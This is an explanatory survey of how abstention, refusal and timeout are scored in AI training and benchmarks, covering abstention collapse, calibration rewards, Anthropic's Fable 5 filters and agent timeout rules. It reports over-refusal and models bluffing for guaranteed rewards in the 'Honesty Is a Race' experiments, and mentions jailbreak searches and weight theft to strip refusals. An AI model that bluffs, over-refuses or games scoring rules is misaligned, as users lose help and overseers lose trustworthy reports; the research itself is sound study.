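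Their remedy, KARL, makes the abstention score depend on whether any response in the group is right. If at least one is right, KARL treats the question as one the model can answer and scores an abstention −1, the same as an error. If none is right, an abstention scores +1 and an error −1. In the group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, each abstention now gets an advantage of −0.25 instead of +0.5.

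KARL also trains in two stages. The first uses a plain right-or-wrong reward for part of the data. Groups without a right answer have no effect under this reward, so the model can improve before it learns to abstain on the questions it still can't answer. The second stage uses the changing abstention score for all the data. The table shows results, in per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

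| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| Scores 1, 0, −1 | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |

KARL gets more questions right than the fixed three-valued reward but also makes more errors. Among these models, it scores best when the penalty for an error is between about 0.5 and 1.5 times the reward for a right answer. Above 1.5, the fixed reward does better. KARL's rule for when to encourage abstention depends on whether the group contains a right answer, not on how serious an error would be, so a developer who needs a very cautious model can't get one just by raising L.

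### When the pull towards the original model fades

Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model, called a KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the drift. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that this penalty can fail to correct a model that has begun to abstain on everything.

Let s be the model's chance of answering a question, v the log-odds of that chance (the logarithm of s/(1 − s)), v₀ the original model's log-odds, and q the chance that an answer is right. With β as the strength of the KL penalty, the two forces on v are

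$$\text{reward: } s(1-s)\,[\,q - L(1-q)\,] \qquad \text{pull back: } -\beta\, s(1-s)\,(v - v_0)$$

The pull back toward the original model and the push from the reward both contain the factor s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 questions. If the original model answered 88% of questions, v₀ is about 2, and the pull back is about 0.5β at s = 0.5. At s = 0.0001 it is only about 0.001β, although the model is now much further from where it started. The push from the reward also shrinks, even on questions the model would get right.

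According to Che and colleagues, this collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average, the questions share the signal that decides whether to answer, and abstaining is an action the model chooses during training. Their proof covers a simplified model in which that shared signal is bounded. A model with an independent setting for each question wouldn't collapse.

The training curve looks healthy during a collapse. If answering everything loses points, the average reward starts below zero and climbs towards zero as the model stops answering. Che and colleagues derive that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, and call this the collapse law.

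The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5 models with short factual questions. The model's first token had to be one of two markers, one for answering and one for abstaining, so the researchers could read off the exact chance of each. On 500 questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had answered reliably, its median chance of answering fell from nearly 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the questions the model usually got wrong, and the median stayed at 1. This is good evidence that the reward signal from the hard questions had made the model abstain on the easy ones.

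One run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It answered almost no questions for about 6,000 more steps, then began answering again on its own. So a collapse isn't always permanent, though few developers would wait that long for a recovery.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation creates another problem. If one response in a group of eight is an answer and the other seven are abstentions, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of L. Once answers are rare, training behaves as if L were 1. A penalty of 4.5 is meant to make the model answer only when it is at least 82% sure, but training now encourages it to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. Some training methods discard groups with identical scores and sample new ones, but this doesn't fix the collapse either, because Che and colleagues show that it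 leaves the average push per sampled response unchanged.

### A race between abstaining and improving

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a simple test for which way a run will go. The model can take a sure payment b or make an attempt that pays r if a checker accepts it and nothing otherwise. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, attempts earn pr on average. In a group of n responses, k of which take the sure payment, the expected advantages are

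$$A_{\text{sure}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr) \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}\,(pr - b)$$

Every mixed group therefore favours attempts on average if pr/b is above 1, and the sure payment if it is below 1.

In the main experiments, a model can get a guaranteed reward by bluffing. For instance, when asked to judge whether a program has a bug, the model can claim that there is one and supply an input on which the program fails, which the checker can confirm. Or it can call the program correct and get the guaranteed reward without any check.

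The test also applies to three-valued rewards. Adding L to every score gives 0 for an error, a guaranteed reward of b = L for an abstention, and r = 1 + L for a right answer. The condition pr/b > 1 then becomes p > L/(1+L), which is Chow's rule from the previous section, except that p is the model's average accuracy over the training questions. A run can therefore go wrong on questions where the model's chance of answering correctly is well above the threshold.

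The success rate p rises during training because the checker rewards only successful attempts. When p starts just below the threshold, attempts become rarer at first. If p rises above the threshold before they disappear, training favours them again.

Bottman and Oblomkov studied this most closely in Datalog, a small logic language, where the model must say whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. When pr/b started at 0.95, 77% of attempts initially succeeded. In all four runs, the model's share of honest verdicts fell, in one case from 99% to 6%, and then recovered to between 68 and 85%. By then the success rate had reached 86 or 87%, which raised pr/b to about 1.06. When pr/b started at 0.80, the model stopped making attempts before it could improve enough, and every run collapsed.

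To check that improvement caused the recovery, they also trained models under a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with probability equal to the original model's success rate, so getting better did not increase the reward. Every lottery run that started below the threshold collapsed, including all four at 0.95. This comparison is the strongest part of the paper because the two rewards have the same average at the start and differ only in whether they depend on skill.

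They then tested abstention on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were right, so the predicted break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3.

| Error penalty L | Accuracy needed | pr/b at the start | Abstentions after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1.90 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 1.07 | 3% |
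| 2.9 | 75% | 0.94 | about 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 0.78 | at least 99% (two runs) |

With L at 2.9, the model's accuracy started below the required 75% but passed it within 40 steps, and the model kept answering. With L at 9.4, accuracy reached 77 to 80%, well below the required 90%, and the model stopped answering. It abstained even on problems the original model had solved in all eight attempts. At the lowest penalties, the models still answered most of the problems on which abstaining would have scored better. Average accuracy over all questions affected whether a model abstained more than its chance of solving each one did.

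A developer can use the race to plan training. Bottman and Oblomkov's "generous, then cut" schedule first rewards attempts generously so that the model improves, then lowers the reward once the model succeeds often enough to keep pr/b above 1. In one Datalog run, the model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then with rewards that had given the original model a ratio of 0.95. It stayed 89 to 99% honest and avoided the deep dip. In a harder version of the task, three runs that began with a generous phase ended at 78 to 82% honest, while runs without one ended at 20 to 47%.

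For abstention, the same schedule would start with a small error penalty and raise it once the model's accuracy exceeds L/(1+L). Nobody seems to have tested this exact schedule, but KARL follows similar reasoning by improving accuracy in its first stage and calibrating abstention in its second.

Rewarding attempts too heavily can also backfire. At a ratio of 3, two models trained to find bugs called about half of correct programs buggy, because the encouragement to report bugs carried over to programs that had none.

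### Why some runs succeed and others collapse

The Granite and Qwen results from MedMCQA fit this test well. Before training, Granite got about 48% of its answers right when it could abstain. With errors scored at −1, an abstention score of −0.25 gives a pr/b of 1.28, and Granite kept answering. A score of 0 gives 0.96, and it mostly abstained. A score of 0.3 gives 0.74, and it always abstained. Qwen started at about 71%, so its ratio stayed above 1 even at a score of 0.3, and it kept answering most questions. Jha and colleagues didn't design their study to test this, and GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation, which can move the threshold, so the close match may be partly luck.

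The puzzle models of Mohamadi and colleagues may also have gone through a race. At L = 10, the model's abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret this as the model learning where to abstain. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest instead that answers became rare, improved, and recovered just in time, whereas at L = 20 they did not recover in time. Both explanations could be true, since the recovered model did abstain selectively. A lottery run on the same puzzles could distinguish between them, but neither team did one.

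TruthRL's success is harder to reconcile with the collapse law. Che and colleagues give two reasons why the two don't conflict. TruthRL uses L = 1, so GRPO's division can't distort the penalty, and its training questions may have been easy enough that answering everything didn't lose points. The second reason fits Llama with retrieved documents, which got more CRAG questions right than wrong before training. It fits less well without retrieval, where the untrained Qwen2.5-7B got 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong, so answering everything lost points. After three-valued training, it abstained on about 66% of questions but still answered the rest, getting 24.9% right and 8.7% wrong.

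The same is true of the fixed three-valued reward in KARL's experiments, where the final Llama model still answered nearly half the questions. Losing points on average is therefore not enough to cause a complete collapse. Che and colleagues list this loss only as a necessary condition, and they built their question mixtures to meet it. They also made the model choose between answering and abstaining at its first token. A model that reasons first may tell easy questions from hard ones before it decides, which would weaken the link between the two kinds of question. They haven't tested letting the model abstain in its own words at any point in its reply.

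The length of a run also matters. Bottman and Oblomkov describe some collapses after 100 steps as apparently permanent, but the 7-billion-parameter model of Che and colleagues recovered after more than 6,000 steps. Most training budgets are too small for this difference to matter in practice.

### Paying for stated confidence

Another approach removes abstention from training altogether. The model always answers, states how confident it is, and is free to be unsure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proposed a reward of this kind, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c for the stated confidence, the reward is

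$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far probability estimates are from actual outcomes. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%, while a right answer scores 0.99 and 0.19 at those same levels.

The Brier score is proper, which means that a model gets the best average score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is q, the expected penalty is

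$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The model's statement affects only the first part, which is smallest when c = q. Overstating and understating confidence both lose points.

The Brier score alone would be a poor training reward, though. A model that is right with probability q and reports q as its confidence loses q(1 − q) on average. This loss is greatest at q = 0.5 and zero at q = 0, so a model that gets a question right 30% of the time could improve its score by always answering wrongly and reporting 0% confidence. The separate point for a right answer removes that incentive, because the average reward becomes q − q(1 − q) = q², which grows with accuracy.

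Che and colleagues point out that a model that states 0% confidence still gains nothing by improving, because a right answer scores 1 − 1 = 0 and a wrong answer also scores 0. They recommend giving more than one point for correctness and use two in their experiments.

Damani and colleagues report that RLCR made stated confidence much more accurate without lowering the model's accuracy on questions. Che and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with their version of the reward, on the same kind of question mixture that had caused the collapse. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. They then applied a confidence threshold after training, and the share of questions the model answered rose from 47% to about 80%. Their single run with a 7-billion-parameter model ended at 94% accuracy, with 98% of questions answered. However, they used a small trained readout to estimate confidence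 from the model's internal activations, rather than taking it from the model's words. They did not test whether stated confidence would work as well in their setting, and they cite evidence that it follows a model's commitment to an answer more closely than its chance of being right.

Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on MATH. A model trained in the style of RLCR matched theirs when errors carried no penalty but did worse at every penalty above zero, especially the high ones. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because it used a separate model for each penalty, while a single confidence-trained model has to handle them all. Still, the result suggests that training for a known penalty can give better decisions when it works, so avoiding collapse isn't the only consideration.

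Rewarding a model for stating its confidence doesn't settle when the system should answer. A stated confidence of 70% is useful, but someone must still decide whether it is high enough, which again depends on how bad an error would be. The advantage is that a developer can choose the threshold after training and set it differently for a medical service and a quiz game.

### Questions that lack needed information

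Some questions can't be answered, however much the model knows, because they leave something out. Shi and colleagues trained models to recognise such cases by replacing 10% of the mathematics problems used in training with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by deleting a key fact, making a condition vague, or introducing a contradiction. The model earned a point only for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable problem or giving the right answer to an ordinary one.

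Abstention on unanswerable word problems rose from 8% after ordinary training to 85% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 0% to 79% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The effect extended to factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 99% of these. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, hardly changed when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, and needed 30% for abstention to rise.

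The models lost some accuracy on ordinary problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a small set of competition problems. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy on ordinary problems dropped from 36% to 25%. Shi and colleagues don't report how much of the loss came from needless abstention and how much from wrong answers. Flawed training data could also explain some of the loss. When two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's problems, they judged about 87% to be properly unanswerable. If some of the others still had a solution, training scored the right answer as a mistake.

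Unlike a penalty for errors, this reward doesn't discourage guessing on hard problems that are clearly answerable. Suppose a model assigns probability u to a problem being unanswerable, and probability q to solving it if it is answerable. Abstaining earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)q. If u is 0, the model should always guess, however hard the problem. A model could do very well on tests of missing information and still invent answers to difficult but answerable problems. To discourage that, a developer would also have to score errors below abstentions on answerable problems.

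Also, only one kind of good reply to an incomplete question earns credit. A model that pointed out the missing number and asked for it would score 0, the same as one that made up a number.

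## How refusals are scored

Whether a model should refuse depends on the request, so no single score for refusals can suit every prompt. Most test designers therefore build separate tests for different kinds of prompt, and the same refusal counts as correct on one test and wrong on another.

### One reply, four scores

Imagine a model that replies "No comment" to everything.

| Test | Its score | What a system trained only on this score would learn |
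|---|---|---|
| Capability test | 0% correct | Never refuse, and guess when unsure |
| Harmful-request test | 100% safe | Refuse everything |
| Over-refusal test | 0% answered | Comply with everything |
| TruthfulQA | 100% truthful | Avoid saying anything that could be false |

A capability test usually compares the reply with an answer key, so it marks a refusal wrong. AA-Omniscience is an exception, since it gives a refusal 0 and an error −1. A harmful-request test contains only prompts that a model should refuse.

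Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) wrote TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. They count a reply as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "no comment" counts as truthful. To prevent a model from scoring well by always refusing, they also score whether each reply is informative and report the share of replies that are both truthful and informative. A model that always says "No comment" gets 0% on that combined measure.

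Over-refusal tests measure how often models refuse harmless requests. XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024), includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, the test's 450 prompts pair such questions with unsafe lookalikes to detect both excessive caution and unsafe compliance. The lab now marks the test as saturated, so its scores probably differ little between current models.

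Developers report how often a model responds harmlessly to harmful requests together with how often it refuses benign ones, because either rate alone is easy to improve. A model that only became more cautious would improve on the first rate and get worse on the second. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, for example, reports both a high rate of harmless responses and a low rate of over-refusal.

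How cautious a model should be depends on the stakes. Let h be the chance that a request is harmful, C the loss from answering a harmful request and B the loss from refusing a harmless one. Refusing is better when

$$hC > (1-h)B \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad h > \frac{B}{B+C}$$

This is Chow's threshold for abstaining, with different costs. If C is 99 times B, the model should refuse any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Close to that threshold, it will refuse about 99 harmless requests for every harmful one. A developer may therefore deliberately accept a lot of over-refusal.

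### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but adds classifiers. These are separate AI systems that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knowingly launched with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

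When a request was blocked in Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it. This fallback lowers B, the loss from blocking a harmless request, which makes a broad filter easier to justify. Most evaluators used the API, the interface for developers, where a blocked request ended in a refusal unless they had switched the fallback on. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* notes that, for a refusal, the API returns a stop reason with status code 200, the web code for success. A scoring program that ignored the stop reason could easily record the refusal as a wrong answer.

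Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. On benchmarks, the rate depended on the subject. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks in about 8% of tasks across its Intelligence Index and in 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, mostly on scientific questions. It recorded 2% on GDPval-AA, a test of real-world work tasks.

Evaluators then had to decide whose answers to count. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, compares their choices. Some published blended scores that included Opus 4.8's answers. Others counted refusals as failures, or separated out the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone.

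| Test | Blended | Refusals as failures | Untouched tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | 64.9 | | |
| Vals AI, overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% | |
| Vals AI, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% | |
| Agents' Last Exam | 22.0% | | 22.8% |

Vals AI, an independent testing company, published scores for Fable 5 both with the fallback and with refusals counted as failures. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company used the fallback because the API refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

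The two GPQA scores also show roughly how often the filters blocked Fable 5. The 37.6-point difference between them is the share of all questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after Fable 5 was blocked, so the filters blocked at least 37.6% of questions. They blocked at most 44.4%, because Fable 5 itself answered 55.6% of all questions correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it was allowed to answer was therefore between 89% and 100%, so its 94th place is almost no evidence of how much science it knows.

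The overall index hardly moved. If it is a weighted average, GPQA Diamond can make up at most about 0.6% of it, because with a larger weight, the 37.6-point drop on GPQA Diamond would have lowered the index by more than 0.22 points. A user who looked only at the index would not have known that the model refused questions across large parts of biology.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the scoring convention might have changed which model came first. Fable 5 scored 53% with the fallback, a little over 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8. Counting every blocked question as a failure could have lowered Fable 5's score by up to 9 points.

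Agents' Last Exam, which tests long tasks with checkable outcomes, was harder to score because the switch to Opus 4.8 could come in the middle of a task. The software recorded the switch in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to see which model had done the work. They reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, which doesn't quite fit their other figures. Tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 17.6%, and if they made up 35% of the total, the blended score would be 21.0%, not the reported 22.0%. The evaluators may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently.

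The ARC Prize Foundation published no verified score. Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, and the foundation would not expose its private test questions on those terms.

### What each score measures

A blended score measures what a user receives with the fallback model switched on, so it describes two models even though a leaderboard lists it under one name. A score that counts refusals as failures measures what a user receives without the fallback. Someone choosing a model for a biology laboratory would need the second score, or at least a blended score for biology alone.

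Scoring only the untouched tasks comes closer to measuring the model itself, but the filters don't remove tasks at random. The same runs can produce very different scores depending on the method, as the results for the next version show. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a blended score of 22.90% (60 passes) on SRE Bench, where fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. Counting those 195 tasks as failures lowers the score to 10.69% (28 passes). Scoring only the 67 tasks that Fable 5.1 completed alone raises it to 42%, since the model passed 28 of them.

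The pass rate on the other 195 tasks was 16%. This may be because the older models are weaker, but the filters may also have removed the hardest tasks. If they did, 42% overstates what Fable 5.1 could do on the whole benchmark.

Comparing models on the same untouched tasks reduces this problem. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone and 24.0% on the full set, so those tasks were about as hard for it as the full set. Fable 5 trailed it by 1 point on those tasks and by 2 on the full set. An evaluator would still need to run Fable 5 without the filters to learn how it would have done on the tasks it never got to finish.

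It is also hard to define which tasks count as untouched for agents. LatchBio, which tested Fable 5.1 on biology benchmarks, found that on most of them, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median case, it had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. In 40% of these refusals, it had opened a data file, which suggests something in the data may have set off the filter. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can end a run.

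Filters can also change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 soon after its launch and later re-released it with added safeguards. Mercor ran its coding test APEX-SWE on both releases. The pass rate dropped from 61.3% to 59.3% on tasks about connecting software systems, but from 69.7% to 50.3% on tasks about diagnosing faults from operating data. Then, in August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own tests. A score from June doesn't describe either of the later systems, so evaluators should publish the date and fallback rate with each score.

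Since then, evaluators have mostly reported blended scores. Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's default fallback, which produced about 4% of the output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* likewise labels the November version "Default Fallback" beside its score of 65. Such a score can now mix three models, because flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. For Fable 5.1, Vals AI also published an overall index that counts fallback-assisted tasks as failures, which lowers the result from 67.87% to 66.85%.

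The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* keeps the safeguards on for most tests, but for cybersecurity and protein design it gives the scores of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two are the same underlying model, so where both have scores, comparing them shows the effect of the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by agents, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, so the safeguards barely lower the score there.

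### Rewarding a good refusal

Filters act on a finished model, but developers also train the model itself to refuse, which requires a reward. Rewarding only helpfulness would discourage every refusal, and rewarding only safety would encourage the model to refuse everything.

One solution is to decide in advance which requests call for a refusal, and then grade how the model refuses. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI describe this method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Their policy sorts requests into three groups. The model should comply with the first, refuse the second briefly, and refuse the third more gently. The third group includes requests that suggest a risk of self-harm. In a brief refusal, the model should give a short apology and say it can't help, without lecturing the user.

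A language model then checks each reply against simple statements, such as "the reply contains an apology" or "the reply is judgmental". The reward for a reply y to a prompt x is

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where the first term comes from an ordinary helpfulness reward model, φᵢ is the grader's estimate that statement i is true, and wᵢ is its weight. The researchers fit the weights so that ideal replies outrank poor ones, and poor ones outrank unacceptable ones, in the total reward. The fit has to take the helpfulness term into account, because that term may favour a harmful but useful answer by a wide margin.

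Under this scheme, a refusal's score depends on the request and on the refusal's tone. A polite refusal scores well on a request for bomb-making instructions and badly on a question about Python processes, while a preachy one loses points on both. Mistakes in sorting the requests directly affect training, so putting a harmless request in the refusal group trains the model to over-refuse.

Mu and colleagues compute an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests a model handles safely and the share of harmless requests it does not refuse. A model trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, and a baseline trained on human feedback scored 91.7. A model that handled every harmful request safely but refused 15% of harmless ones would score about 92, and one that refused everything would score 0.

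### Scoring the output

Sorting requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse works poorly when the same question could come from a student or an attacker. Someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework may be planning a display or building a bomb. The model has to guess the person's intention, and either choice may be badly wrong.

OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-5 in 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) reward the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety policy, whatever the user's intention. One grader scores the safety s of the output and another its helpfulness h, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

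$$R = h \times s$$

A reply can earn helpfulness points without doing what the user asked, for instance by explaining why it can't go further and suggesting a safe alternative. The invented scores below show why the researchers multiply the two numbers instead of adding them.

| Reply to the firework question | h | s | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
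| General explanation with one risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| General explanation and safety advice | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Refusal with a reason and an alternative | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the helpfulness and safety scores are added, a completely unsafe answer can still get a full point for helpfulness, and a very helpful but only slightly safe reply would score higher than a bare refusal. Multiplying the scores gives any answer with a safety score of 0 a total of 0, however helpful it is.

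A weakness of the product is that a bare refusal with no helpfulness points earns 0, the same as dangerous instructions. If a group of sampled replies contained only those two kinds, every advantage would be 0 and training would not favour the refusal. The reward therefore relies on the helpfulness grader giving some credit to a well-explained refusal, so that training has a safe reply to favour.

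Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5, which was trained with safe completions, with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. Because the two models differ in many other ways, the researchers also ran a controlled comparison of the two training methods. In both comparisons, the model trained with safe completions was safer, particularly on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and substantially more helpful. Its remaining unsafe replies were also less severe. A test that only counts refusals can easily miss this last result, because it scores a slightly too specific explanation the same as complete instructions.

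Anthropic's fallback in 2026 also gives the user something between a full answer and a refusal, but by handing the question to a weaker model. Evaluators can detect that handover in the logs, but they can't detect a safe completion the same way, because the model finishes normally and no stop code marks the parts it held back. On a capability test, a deliberately general answer will look incomplete.

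### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Developers also test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. In these tests, scoring a refusal as a failure can make a dangerous model look harmless. Suppose a model could complete 60% of a set of attack tasks but refuses 90% of them at random. If refusals count as failures, it scores 6%, even though an attacker who finds a way around the refusals could use it to complete 60% of the tasks.

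Attackers look for ways around a model's safeguards. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that over 1,000 hours of testing in an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. It also reported that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that define it, can run it without external filters and train away its remaining refusals.

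Evaluators therefore often test capability on a version that has no filters and is trained to comply with every request. They test the safeguards separately and count a refusal in those tests as a success. Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged responses instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. The model made no progress on the tasks, which is evidence about the classifiers but not about the underlying model's capability. The evidence about that capability comes from Mythos. In the results published with Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3% on CyScenarioBench and 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, both cybersecurity tests.

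Outside observers can make this distinction only if developers publish the unfiltered results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged Google DeepMind to publish them because they better reflect a model's true capabilities.

When a model's weights are public, its unfiltered version matters most, because anyone can retrain the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, before its release, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a determined attacker might. Even after that training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged below its threshold for high risk in both fields. A test of the original gpt-oss that counted refusals as failures could not have shown that the retrained model was less capable than o3, because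 a low score might only have meant that the original refused to try.

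## Timeouts and early exits in agent benchmarks

An agent can stop partway through a task because it runs out of time or marks the task as finished too soon. Benchmark designers have more ways to score this unfinished run than a language model's response that hits the token limit before giving an answer, which usually leaves nothing to check, because the agent leaves files, database entries or a half-built program.

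### Four rules for a run that hits its limit

Suppose a task has four equally important parts. When time runs out, one agent has saved three of them, and another has saved all four but is still checking its work.

| Rule | Three parts saved | All four saved, still checking |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic zero | 0 | 0 |
| Pass or fail, based on the state left behind | 0 | 1 |
| Partial credit | 0.75 | 1 |
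| Discard and rerun | Another attempt | Another attempt |

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether personal assistants improve by remembering earlier sessions, uses the first rule. It gives a timed-out or crashed episode 0 without rerunning it, so the score depends on the servers as well as the agent. Most agents get 300 seconds per episode. With the same agent software, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 27 seconds and Kimi K2.6 averaged 258. Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to a slow connection to Kimi, which may well have lost points to its provider's delays because its average was so close to the limit.

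Terminal-Bench, which gives agents technical tasks on the command line, follows the second rule. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does much the same. Its agents write a program that recreates a filmed scene in a simulator, and the evaluator takes the program as it stands when the agent submits it or the budget runs out.

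Partial credit needs a way to measure progress. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, split each of 46 long command-line tasks into K subtasks. A grader gives subtask k a score r_k between 0 and 1, and the reward is the weighted average

$$R = \frac{w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K}$$

The weights w_k are equal by default, though the final goal sometimes has a larger weight. A task counts as solved if R is at least 0.95. Neither Kimi K2.6 nor Grok 4.20 solved any tasks, but Kimi's average reward was 0.25 and Grok's was 0.10, and Kimi came close to solving five tasks. Across all 17 models, 50 runs reached 0.95 and another 90 scored between 0.75 and 0.95.

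An average reward can also overstate the performance of an agent that starts many jobs and completes none. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports both a success rate and a task score for simulated robots in its benchmark, Mind2Act World. The success rate counts a timeout as a failure. The task score ranges from 0 to 100 and credits progress, but reaches 100 only if the robot completes the whole task.

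The fourth rule is to discard any attempt interrupted by a timeout or technical failure and retry until one run completes cleanly. *EVERYDAY BENCH* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to test agents on 77 everyday requests, such as comparing products and planning trips, with a limit of 3,000 seconds per turn. The score measures the quality of completed work but not how often the agent completes it. An agent that finished half its attempts and did well on 60% of those would score 60%, though a user who asked once would get good work only 30% of the time. Readers would need the number of discarded attempts to calculate the second figure.

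### When to save a draft

These rules also give an agent different reasons to stop or continue. Suppose it has a draft with a 40% chance of passing. More work would raise that to 60%, but the agent might run out of time first. The table shows the agent's expected score under each rule.

| Rule | Submit the draft now | Continue, 20% risk of timeout | Continue, 50% risk of timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
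| Automatic zero | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Grade the state, with the draft saved | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Discard and rerun | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If a timeout automatically scores zero, the agent should submit once the risk of a timeout exceeds one third. If the benchmark grades the state left behind, the agent should save a draft early, work on a copy, and replace the draft only when the new version is better. An agent that edits its only copy may leave it broken when time runs out, in which case the scores in the top row apply. Partial credit adds a reason to do the quick subtasks first. Under the discard rule, a timeout doesn't lower the score, so the agent can attempt the slowest, most ambitious version of the task every time.

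An agent will respond to these incentives only if it knows the scoring rule or if developers train it on similar scores (see "Training agents on runs that did not finish"). Saving a usable draft early is also good practice in real work, which is a reason to grade the state at the end of the run.

### How Terminal-Bench runs end

*Benchmarks as Software* sorts Terminal-Bench trials into passes, finished but wrong answers, and timeouts. It excludes roughly 27% of trials as infrastructure failures, which include failed logins and timeouts that occurred while the environment was still starting up.

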